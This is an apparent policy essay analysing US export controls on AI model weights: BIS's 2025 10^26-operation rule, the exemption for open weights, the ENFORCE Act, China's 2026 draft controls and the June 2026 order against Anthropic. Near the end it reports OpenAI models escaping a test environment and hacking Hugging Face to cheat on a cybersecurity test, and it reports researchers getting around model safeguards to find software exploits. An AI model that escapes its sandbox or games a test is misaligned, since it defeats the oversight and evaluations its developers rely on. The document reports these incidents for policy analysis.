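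This defence is a good argument for testing every model above the line, but a weaker one for requiring a licence after the tests are complete. A developer whose model had failed to help with any weapons task would still have needed a licence to send its weights to an Indian company, and could have expected a refusal. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, an opponent of such thresholds, asked what would happen if 10^26 turned out to be the size of model needed to cure cancer. BIS could have replied that Indian researchers would still be able to use the model remotely, but that would not have shown that keeping the weights from them made anyone safer.

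### What the chip allowances assumed about growth

BIS made a second forecast in the 2025 rule, about computing hardware, and this time it published numbers, in the chip allowances for vetted foreign data-centre companies. The allowances trailed the frontier by about 12 months, or one generation. Each company had a separate limit in each country, which rose over time.

BIS stated the limits in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers used for training, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,824. The first limit, 633 million, equals the TPP of about 40,000 H100s.

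The published schedule supports this conversion. Dividing each of its nine limits by 15,824 gives almost exactly a round number of chips: 40,000, 60,000, and so on up to 320,000. BIS almost certainly set the limits in H100s and then converted them. Fist had also estimated, in CNAS's notes on the executive order, that about 50,000 of the best chips could perform 10^20 operations a second, or 2,000 trillion each. That is very close to the H100's speed with 8-bit numbers, which is twice its speed with 16-bit ones.

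Chips do not run at their peak speed throughout a training run. If 40,000 H100s average 40% of their peak for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, they perform

40,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

| Period | Limit per company per country (million TPP) | Equivalent in H100s | Operations in 90 days at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
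| October–December 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| January–March 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 | 3.7 × 10^26 |
| October–December 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 8.3 × 10^26 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 9.8 × 10^26 |

Different assumptions change the dates by weeks. At 40% of peak speed, 40,000 chips pass 10^26 operations in 73 days. At 30%, the rate Fist considered typical, they take 98 days. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers could halve either time.

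BIS thus expected a company one generation behind to be able to cross the line almost immediately, and to reach nearly ten times the line by 2027. It expected even more of the leaders. The limits trailed the frontier by about a year, so the early 2026 limit of 120,000 H100s shows roughly what BIS thought a leading developer needed in early 2025. That many chips could perform 10^26 operations in 24 days. BIS described models trained at the 10^26 scale as the next generation, repeating what officials had said in October 2023, but the industry had advanced since then. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that developers had publicly released two models above 10^26 by April 2025.

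This forecast was not extravagant. The limits grew eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027, doubling every eight months. That is slower than the six-month doubling time that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives for training frontier models, though developers can also add operations by training for longer or using lower-precision numbers. BIS held the limit constant through 2027 and left later years to annual reviews.

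The cap on ordinary licences for most other countries also implies that BIS expected that a model could soon be above 10^26 and still be behind the frontier. The cap was 790 million TPP, or nearly 50,000 H100s, for each country through 2027. BIS wrote that this would let companies there develop any model "short of the frontier". If a country linked all those chips into one cluster, the cluster could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

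A fixed line would cover a rapidly growing number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a median estimate of 81. BIS had said it wanted to address only the starkest risks at the frontier, and it provided ways to move the line.

Whether the line should move depends on the kind of danger. If the danger is that a novice will use a model to make a pathogen, the model stays just as dangerous when better ones appear, so BIS should keep the line where it is for as long as it can keep the weights from spreading. If the danger is that a rival state will gain a military advantage, a model matters less once it falls behind the frontier, so BIS should raise the line. The availability of comparable models abroad is also a reason to raise it.

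BIS did not choose between these views. It would have let a vetted Brazilian company own enough chips to train a model with more than 10^26 operations in less than three months, but would not have let the company keep the model's weights in its own data centre.

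## The case for leaving open-weight models free

BIS expected models trained with more than 10^26 operations to make dangerous activities much easier, yet it left developers free to give such models away. A US company could expect BIS to refuse a license to send closed weights to one firm in India, but it could have posted the same weights online for anyone in India or China to download.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defended this exemption in two paragraphs of the preamble. It wrote that no open-weight model was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now".

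### Open models in January 2025

As far as outsiders could tell, BIS was right that no open model had crossed the line. The largest known was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 and said it had trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That figure matches a common rule of thumb, which allows six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data:

6 × 405 billion weights × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

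The exemption therefore had no practical effect when BIS issued it. It would start to matter when someone published a model trained with two and a half times as many operations as Meta's, which seemed likely to happen soon. If open developers had doubled their training operations every six months, the pace Epoch estimated for the largest models, they would have reached 10^26 around April 2025, before companies had to comply with the rule.

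BIS attributed the weakness of open models to closed-model developers' greater computing power and private methods. Neither advantage was secure, because an open developer can pay for a larger training run, and methods spread through research papers, staff who change employers, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). BIS did not estimate how long the gap would last.

The capability gap between open and closed models is a good reason to worry more about closed weights, since a thief gains most from the strongest model. It is a weaker reason to think open weights are safe, because an open model that can help a novice make a pathogen is dangerous even if a closed model could do it better.

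### What BIS thought open weights were good for

BIS began with independent research on whether models are safe and trustworthy. It did not explain why researchers need the weights, but the reasons are well known. With the weights, a researcher can examine the calculations inside a model, retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and repeat an experiment years later on the same model. Through an API, the researcher usually sees only the outputs, and the developer can change or withdraw the model at any time.

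BIS wrote that the same small research groups were working on defences against cyberattacks. Open weights are useful for this work partly because they let defenders keep their code private. A bank's security team may not want to send source code full of unrepaired flaws to an AI company, and with open weights it can search the code on its own machines.

BIS also pointed to small companies with expertise that the leading AI developers lack. It wrote that such companies had used open-weight models to build many of the best translation applications, though it did not name one. Finally, governments and outside researchers could assess the risks of an open model and develop countermeasures.

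These benefits are substantial, but people were getting them from models below 10^26 operations, which 4E091 did not cover. The exemption mattered only for larger open models, and none existed. BIS had weighed the benefits of existing open models against their risks, but it predicted that the next generation would be much more dangerous. The first open model above the threshold would therefore have needed a new assessment. Safety researchers would have had more reason to study that model than any earlier open model, though a translation company could probably have used a smaller one.

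This argument is also in some tension with the one for controlling closed weights. BIS defended the control by writing that APIs could bring the beneficial uses of AI to people across the world. But it also wrote, in defense of open weights, that only a closed model's developer, those who negotiated directly with the developer or a deployer, and thieves could take advantage of the model. That list leaves out ordinary API customers unless signing up for an account counts as negotiating.

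Open weights add little to justify their risks if remote access provides nearly all the benefits. But if many useful projects need the weights themselves, the foreign companies that could not hold closed weights were losing more than BIS acknowledged. How well remote access can replace the weights probably varies by use. A company that wants a chatbot for its customers loses little by renting one, but a laboratory that studies how models work internally can do very little through an API.

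### How far the law required the exemption

Published technology was outside US export controls long before anyone trained a large AI model. Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations removes unclassified technology and software from the regulations once it is published, which includes placing it in a public library, distributing it at an open conference or posting it on a public website. BIS classified model weights as technology, indicated by the "E" in entry 4E091. Posting them online would therefore have exempted them even without Note 1 to the entry, which repeats the exemption.

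This regulation responds to a constitutional problem that the government ran into in the 1990s, when it tried to license the publication of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him that the program was a munition and that he needed a licence to export it, and posting it on the internet would have counted as export. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech protected by the First Amendment.

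In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed with Bernstein, two to one. By then the Commerce Department had taken over most encryption controls. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning that speakers needed official permission before speaking. Courts tolerate prior restraints only with strict safeguards, such as firm deadlines and prompt review by a judge. The encryption rules set no firm deadline, barred judicial review, and gave officials almost unlimited discretion.

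The Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules to let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government of the web address. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

Other courts reached mixed results. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a district court in Washington, D.C., sided with the government over export controls on a floppy disk of encryption code, although anyone could lawfully export the same code printed in a book. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program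 that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the program was partly speech, but held that the government could restrict what the program did.

Model weights are harder to defend as speech than Snuffle was. The *Bernstein* panel relied on the fact that programmers read source code, and stressed that it was not holding all software to be expressive. People don't read a model's 405 billion weights to learn its author's ideas. A developer could reply that researchers study weights and exchange findings about them, and that publishing weights is part of scientific communication. No court had settled the question by January 2025.

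The objection to prior restraint would have been stronger, provided that a court accepted weights as speech. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the statute that usually governs judicial review of agencies, as earlier export law did at the time of Bernstein. A presumption of denial for anyone who wanted to publish would have looked much like the system that the Bernstein panel rejected. BIS could have reduced the risk of a similar ruling by setting deadlines and allowing appeals to a judge.

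The regulation was no obstacle, because BIS can amend it and had already made exceptions. Section 734.7 keeps under control some published encryption software and, since 2020, certain files for making guns that are posted online and ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool. BIS could have added the weights of models above 10^26 operations to those exceptions and waited for a lawsuit.

The exemption was mostly a choice. BIS did not mention the First Amendment in explaining it, and wrote that it was "not today" imposing controls on open weights, which implies it thought it had the power to do so. The encryption cases, which BIS's lawyers surely knew, made a control on publication legally risky but did not rule one out.

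### NTIA's test of marginal risk

BIS could draw on a recent government study, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published on 30 July 2024. NTIA, also part of the Commerce Department, advises the President on telecommunications and internet policy. It wrote the study in response to Biden's October 2023 order, which had asked for advice on such models.

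NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, which Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes as the risks specific to open weights rather than the general risks of AI. NTIA compared open models with closed ones and with other existing technology, and it assessed benefits the same way.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack succeeds 1% of the time when the attacker has a search engine and a library, 1.5% of the time with a closed chatbot as well, and 1.6% of the time with an open model instead of the closed one. The marginal risk of open weights is then 0.1 percentage points, the difference between the open model and the closed chatbot. Comparing the open model with no AI at all would give 0.6 points, six times as much.

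NTIA relied on existing research and more than 300 public comments. Its review covered public safety, effects on society, competition and research, and relations with other countries. It accepted that people with the weights can remove a model's safeguards and that open release lets more malicious users reach the model. But it also found that open weights spread control of AI beyond a few large companies and let people use a model without sharing their data with its developer. NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

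NTIA therefore advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the open weights of systems then available. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if necessary. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the government should collect evidence by encouraging standards, conducting and supporting safety research and, "if appropriate", compelling audits and disclosures. NTIA wanted these to cover closed models too.

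At the second stage, officials would choose indicators for particular risks and set thresholds that would signal a possible change of policy. One useful indicator was the time open models took to match new abilities of the leading closed models. If closed models showed a dangerous ability and open ones usually followed a year later, the government would have about a year's warning. If the indicators crossed their thresholds, the government could restrict access to weights or reduce the danger in some other way. NTIA proposed this process but did not set the thresholds itself.

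Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing technology, is the right measure for a single release, because a restriction can prevent only the harm that would not have happened anyway. It can mislead over a series of releases, because each new open model becomes part of the existing technology against which officials judge the next. Ten models could each add a tenth of a percentage point to an attacker's 1% chance of success. Each would look acceptable, but together they would double the chance to 2%. A government using this test should also track the total added risk since a fixed date.

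The plan to monitor also depended on speed, because nobody can recall open weights once they are released. The government would have to notice the danger in closed models, agree on a response and bring it into force before an open developer caught up. BIS could have issued another interim final rule quickly, but officials would first have needed working tests and agreed thresholds. BIS cited NTIA's report and promised that the government would continue to monitor open models, but did not say what finding would make it reconsider.

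### Private models built on open ones

The exemption for published weights left a gap that could have caused problems for ordinary users. BIS counted later training towards a model's total. If a company downloaded an open model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and trained it a little further on its own documents, it would have an unpublished model above the 10^26 threshold. The company would then have needed a licence to send its version abroad, although anyone could download the original.

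Note 1 to 4E091 prevented this by limiting extra training. A company could add up to a fixed number of operations or 25% of the figure in Note 2, whichever was higher. That figure was the number of operations needed to match the most advanced published model, so the 25% limit did not depend on which model the company had started from.

The document gives the fixed number as 2 × 10^25 operations in the preamble and 2.5 × 10^25 in the control text. The control text is binding, and its number also makes more sense because it is exactly 25% of 10^26. With that number, the percentage replaces the fixed number once the Note 2 figure passes 10^26, compared with 8 × 10^25 under the preamble's number. BIS probably rounded or mistyped the number in the preamble.

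The table gives invented cases in which the published model is the best one available and its own training sets the Note 2 figure.

| Operations in the published model | Private extra training | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 | Free, because the total is below 10^26 |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.14 × 10^26 | Free under the control text; controlled under the preamble |
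| 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | Free, because the allowance is 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | Controlled |

The first row uses the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The allowance made no difference for a model that small, because even the full 2.5 × 10^25 extra operations would have left the total well below 10^26. It could matter only for a published model above 7.5 × 10^25 operations. None was known in January 2025, so BIS was providing for open models it expected to appear.

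BIS described the permitted extra training as "relatively small", but it is small only compared with the training of frontier models. The fixed amount in the control text exceeds the leaked estimate for all of GPT-4's training and would cost about $25 million, at $100 million for 10^26 operations. Removing a model's safeguards, or training it further on papers about pathogens, would normally take a tiny fraction of that. The allowance therefore did nothing to stop someone from making an open model more dangerous. A limit low enough to catch such work would also have caught almost every ordinary business that adapted an open model. Anyone abroad could still have downloaded the same model and done the dangerous training there.

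### China's draft controls of 2026

China's proposed export controls on AI technology would also exempt what is already public. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology asked for comments on adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The exemption would cover technology that has already entered the public domain, for instance through an open-source release or an academic paper.

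For new releases, Xie and Huang (2026) report in *Commerce Ministry Explains Revision of the Export Technology Catalogue*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, that a Chinese developer who wants to open-source a listed technology would use automatic licensing. The ministry says this would generally allow the export as soon as the developer files. Under the 2025 rule, an American developer could publish weights without notifying BIS. The Chinese draft is closer to the American encryption rules of 2000, under which people could publish source code but had to notify the government.

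A filing requirement is a small burden on an honest developer, and it lets the government learn what is about to become public. It also gives officials a chance to object, whether or not they are supposed to. BIS could have required the same notice from anyone about to publish a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That rule would have been easier to defend in court than a presumption of denial.

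The two governments took nearly the same position on remote access. Xie and Huang report that foreigners could use restricted Chinese models through APIs, apps and websites without export controls. Installing such a model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could qualify for automatic licensing. BIS had similarly let US companies keep 4E091 weights in their own foreign data centres without applying for a licence. The Chinese draft is looser in that it would not control small versions of restricted models that run on a user's own device.

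China also defined some of its categories by what a technology does. It would prohibit the export of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology for using AI to help find software flaws. The ministry warned that such tools could threaten national security if non-state actors obtained them, a concern similar to BIS's fear about terrorists and stolen weights.

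The similarity suggests that export controls can workably treat published weights, closed weights and remote access separately. The similarity is weak evidence that publishing powerful weights is safe, since China has its own commercial reasons to keep releases easy. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that developers around the world were turning to Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones.

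The ministries accepted comments until 15 November 2026. Until they adopt a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. On 22 October, according to the same article, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster reported that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas.

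## Two rival cases: control open weights too, or license no weights

BIS took a middle position in January 2025 by requiring licences for the strongest closed weights but not for published ones. Some critics thought published weights were more dangerous and should have been controlled too. Others thought the government should not license weights at all. Both groups could use BIS's own reasoning to argue against its position.

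### The case for controlling published weights

BIS justified its presumption of denial by pointing to what could happen if a single copy were diverted. A developer that posts weights online makes them available to everyone, including terrorist groups that could never have broken into a guarded data centre. Yet BIS required less of developers that shared their weights more widely, which some critics call the open-weight paradox.

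The invented example given earlier assumed a 10% chance of a leak, a 5% chance that the weights would reach a murderous group and a 5% chance that the model would make its attack succeed, or 1 in 4,000 overall. Publication makes the leak certain. If the group is also certain to get the weights, the chance rises to 1 in 20, or 200 times higher. The increase would be smaller if such groups are rare or uninterested in AI, but publication still removes the need for theft, the hardest step for a small group.

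Foreign armed forces can also download published models. By 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military had built ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions, on Meta's Llama 2 13B. But a licence requirement at 10^26 operations would not have stopped them. Meta trained the model's 13 billion weights on about 2 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a six-hundredth of the threshold.

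By 2026 the concern had shifted towards models that Chinese companies publish. CNAS (2026) argues for restricting them, partly because their safeguards are weak. It cites tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of the requests. The tests are good evidence that the DeepSeek model would comply with criminals' requests more often, but weaker evidence of added danger, since a model can comply with a request for help with a romance scam without giving the scammer any new information.

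Supporters of control can answer the constitutional objection by distinguishing weights from readable source code, as Rozenshtein (2024) does in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. Those protections could help the system survive a lawsuit.

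### The ENFORCE Act

The best-known attempt to give BIS broader powers came eight months before the 2025 rule. On 8 May 2024, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act with one other Republican and two Democrats. The introduced text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), would have let the President require Americans to get a licence before exporting a "covered artificial intelligence system".

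The bill defined these systems by what they could do and did not mention training operations. A system qualified if it performed well at tasks that seriously threatened national security. The bill gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for experts or non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across a wide range of targets;
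- evading human control through deception.

A system also qualified if it "could foreseeably be modified to exhibit" such abilities, even if its developer had added safeguards. This clause matters most for open models, because anyone can modify them. The definition was temporary, and Commerce would have had a year to write its own in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

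A definition based on capabilities addresses the danger directly and would have covered a small model trained on biological data, which 4E091 missed. But a developer can count its training operations in advance, whereas it may not know until it has run extensive tests whether someone could modify its model to help with a weapon.

Supporters of the bill disagreed with opponents, and apparently with each other, about whether it covered published weights. McCaul said in a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bill would let BIS control closed systems "without stifling U.S. innovation or affecting open-source models". The CyberWire, a cybersecurity news service, reported that the bill would remove obstacles to controlling exports of open-source AI. Civil-liberties and open-technology groups warned in a letter published by the ACLU (2024) that the bill would let Commerce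 "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems. They asked Congress to tell BIS to apply its existing published-software exemption to AI.

The bill's text supports the critics. It would have allowed licence requirements for covered systems "including items that are not subject to control under this subchapter". Published weights seem to fit that description, since publication takes technology outside the export regulations. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions law, also protects exports of information unless they fall under certain older export controls. The bill would have replaced the reference to those controls with one to the Export Control Reform Act, so material controlled under the newer law would have lost the protection. McCaul may not have intended to restrict open models, but a later President could have used the power to do so.

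Supporters stressed that the bill created a power but did not itself restrict anything. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024) argued that BIS had unclear authority over AI systems because a neural network's abilities, unlike those of ordinary software, are stored in a long list of numbers. It noted that the most advanced systems would soon cost billions of dollars to make but would be "essentially costless to move across borders". The sponsors' summary, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), added that BIS would gain no power over existing systems. The bill as introduced contained no such exemption, and would have covered an existing system that had a dangerous ability.

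The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, the last action listed in AIP's *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act*. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in early January 2025. Ten days later BIS announced 4E091 under existing law, so it evidently did not think it needed the bill to control closed weights.

### Why BIS wanted to wait for evidence

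BIS required less evidence to control closed weights than open ones. It was willing to license closed weights based on a forecast, but for open weights it proposed to monitor the risks and act later if necessary.

A government can justify licensing closed weights but not open ones, because wrongly restricting open weights would do more harm and so should require stronger evidence. If BIS wrongly refused a licence for closed weights, an Indian company could still use the model through an API. If BIS wrongly stopped a developer from publishing weights, nobody else could study or adapt them, even in the United States, and the developer might have a constitutional claim.

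But irreversibility is a reason to be stricter with publication, because the government can lift a mistaken restriction within months but can never undo a release. BIS's reply was convincing in January 2025, when nobody was known to have published a model above the threshold. It became less convincing with each larger model, unless officials could test models before developers published them.

A better reply is that an American licence cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it would soon release the weights of Kimi K3, which one independent index ranked third among all models. A US licence requirement for publication would have bound Meta but not Moonshot, unless BIS could enforce its claim over weights trained abroad on American chips. Enforcement after Moonshot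 had posted the files would have come too late. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

Published weights also help defenders in ways that a closed model may not. Uren describes how OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because the evidence included real attack commands. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The model processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company.

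An attacker could have used the same model just as freely. Closed-model developers could also have met Hugging Face's need by giving vetted security teams a version with fewer restrictions. But until developers provide that access quickly and reliably, a ban on open weights would leave some defenders worse off than the criminals who ignore it.

### The case against licensing any weights

The software industry had objected to model licences before BIS proposed one. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 members, expressed "grave concerns" in *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024) that licences would delay American releases and leave an opening for foreign firms with weaker safety practices. It also argued that there was no agreed way to measure the risks the bill was meant to address. It wanted to let the reporting system under Biden's 2023 order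 mature before Congress went further.

The complaint about measurement also applies to the 2025 rule, since BIS set its threshold before the government had finished planning its own tests. SIIA's claim that models are "constantly learning and adapting", and therefore unsuitable for licences, is weaker, because a model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again. But developers often release new versions, and an agency that took months over each application might approve a version that its developer had already replaced. BIS could have avoided most of that delay by licensing a series of versions together.

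When the Biden administration was considering the control, Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, said that tight rules for closed models would hurt companies such as OpenAI and help open-source companies such as Meta leap ahead, Axios (2024) reported. He also doubted that officials could track where the software went. BIS agreed that weights were hard to track, but took this as a reason to refuse most applications.

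The competition Mittelsteadt describes would have given developers a reason to publish their weights. A company that could not send closed weights to a customer in India could have avoided the restriction by publishing them. Few companies would have done so merely to avoid a licence, since OpenAI and its closest rivals earn money by selling access to models that nobody else has. The incentive would have been stronger for a company like Meta, which made most of its money elsewhere.

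The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in its comment on the 2025 rule that the weight control created legal uncertainty, burdened small teams and set a precedent for licensing models. The complaint about uncertainty was fair, because BIS gave conflicting accounts of how it would review applications and of how much private training a company could add to an open model.

The burden on small teams is less clear. Few could spend the roughly $100 million it cost to train a model at the threshold, and the rule gave a generous allowance to those that adapted open models. It would have hurt foreign companies that wanted to host a leading closed model, whether they were small or large. The precedent was a more serious worry, because BIS could have lowered the threshold or extended the license requirement to published weights in a later rule.

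Another objection is that restricting one company's model may not restrict the capability. *Model Panic*, from the free-market R Street Institute, asks whether "gating access to a specific capability provider actually controls the capability", or only makes it less convenient to obtain. BIS had used much the same argument for not controlling models below 10^26 operations. The argument is weaker if the nearest Chinese model is a year behind, because requiring a licence may then cause a useful delay.

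A July 2026 article in Lawfare accepts that export controls might be justifiable for a model with strong hacking abilities, but cites the chip controls as a warning, arguing that three years of restrictions failed to produce a lasting lead over China and may have accelerated its progress. Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Those figures are good evidence that customers have alternatives, but weaker evidence about whether the chip controls worked, because customers often choose the cheapest adequate model and Chinese developers might have advanced even faster with more chips.

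### What the exceptions left free

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 comments on the whole rule, which also covered chips and data centres. The chip controls drew much of the opposition. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), chip and AI executives said the rule would hold back development, and European Union officials feared losing access to chips.

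Commerce treated the two controls together when it announced the rescission in May 2025. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation and saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, 2026). It did not explain why the weight control in particular would do this. The Bureau of Industry and Security again treated the framework as a whole in its summary of the November 2026 rule that removed 4E091. So the Trump administration rejected the weight control without publicly answering the argument for it.

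BIS had a good reply to the objection that the rule was too burdensome. Most customers used closed models through APIs, which the rule did not restrict, and licence exception AIA covered companies from the United States and the listed allies. The control would also have applied to very few models at first.

This reply works better for American developers than for customers outside the listed allies. For chips, BIS created an exception for small orders, so a university in India could have imported up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 advanced chips, without a licence. It created no such exception for weights. The two cases differ because a small shipment of chips gives the buyer a little computing power, whereas a single copy of the weights gives away the entire model. But API access would not have helped a hospital in India that could not legally send patient records to a foreign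 server, and the hospital could have expected BIS to refuse it the weights.

The burden would also have grown as more models crossed the threshold. Whether it would have become excessive depends on how quickly BIS raised the threshold and how many customers needed to hold the weights themselves. Neither BIS nor its critics had an estimate of the number of such customers.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

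Thirteen months after it announced the rescission, the Trump administration imposed its own export control on AI models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them, anywhere in the world. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States.

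The licence requirement applied to foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Public reports traced the order to another American company, which had told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. A user could then have the models find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in its reaction (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that the government was singling it out, according to Just Security.

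On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce ended the order on 30 June, eighteen days after it began, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026).

| Measure | Models covered | Published weights | Remote access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act as introduced, May 2024 | Models with dangerous abilities, or that someone could modify to have them | Probably within reach | Probably within reach | Lapsed in January 2025 |
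| 4E091, January 2025 | Closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, with exclusions | Free | Free | Never enforced; removed in November 2026 |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | None existed | Licence needed for every foreigner | Ended after eighteen days |

Lutnick's order was in some ways the reverse of 4E091. BIS had treated remote access as the safe alternative to sending weights abroad, but in June 2026 the government was worried about what people could do through remote access. Licensing weights would not have helped, since people could exploit the reported weakness without holding the weights.

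The legal basis was also more novel. Mayer Brown reports that Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The firm found no precedent for using that regulation to restrict all foreigners worldwide, and Commerce had long held that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, suggesting that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

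The episode partly bears out Cato's fear of a precedent, but Commerce did not use 4E091 to restrict the models and could have claimed the same powers without the 2025 rule. Opponents of licensing had expected less uncertainty without a rule, yet Anthropic had to comply with a private letter that no competitor could have planned for. Just Security warns that Commerce may keep issuing such letters unless the government is willing to adopt broader safety rules. Mayer Brown suggests that officials instead publish a control once they have identified the technical features that worry them. A published control would restore some of 4E091's predictability, and it might use a test of hacking ability instead of a count of operations.

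### Controls on theft and chips

Other American proposals in 2026 targeted foreign companies that copy American models. A bill before the U.S. Congress concerns the unauthorised acquisition of closed models' capabilities, including their weights and architectures. Like 4E091, it responds to the fear of theft, but it targets the thief and would do little to restrict an American developer with a willing foreign customer.

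In July, officials also threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models. Uren reports that, according to a source close to the administration, leading AI companies or their allies lobbied every three to five months for a ban on open-weight models. Uren opposes an outright ban on foreign open models, partly because of the Hugging Face case. Such a ban would stop Americans from using the models, but not foreign attackers.

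In November, BIS chose to control the chips that foreign companies use to train models. This is close to what SIIA wanted in 2024, when it cited a national commission's advice to control hardware, not models. Morrison Foerster explains that the new licence requirement applies when a data centre supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. That equals about 758 H100s, which would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% of their peak speed. The limit is therefore far below what a company would need to train a model at the old threshold, but it does not cover models that have already been trained.

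### The facts in dispute

People can share BIS's fear of catastrophic misuse and still disagree about whether to license all weights, some or none. Three factual questions account for much of the disagreement:

- **Does the number of training operations track danger?** If it does, 10^26 can identify the models worth controlling, whether open or closed. If it does not, a capability test like the one in the ENFORCE Act is better, provided that officials can carry it out in time.
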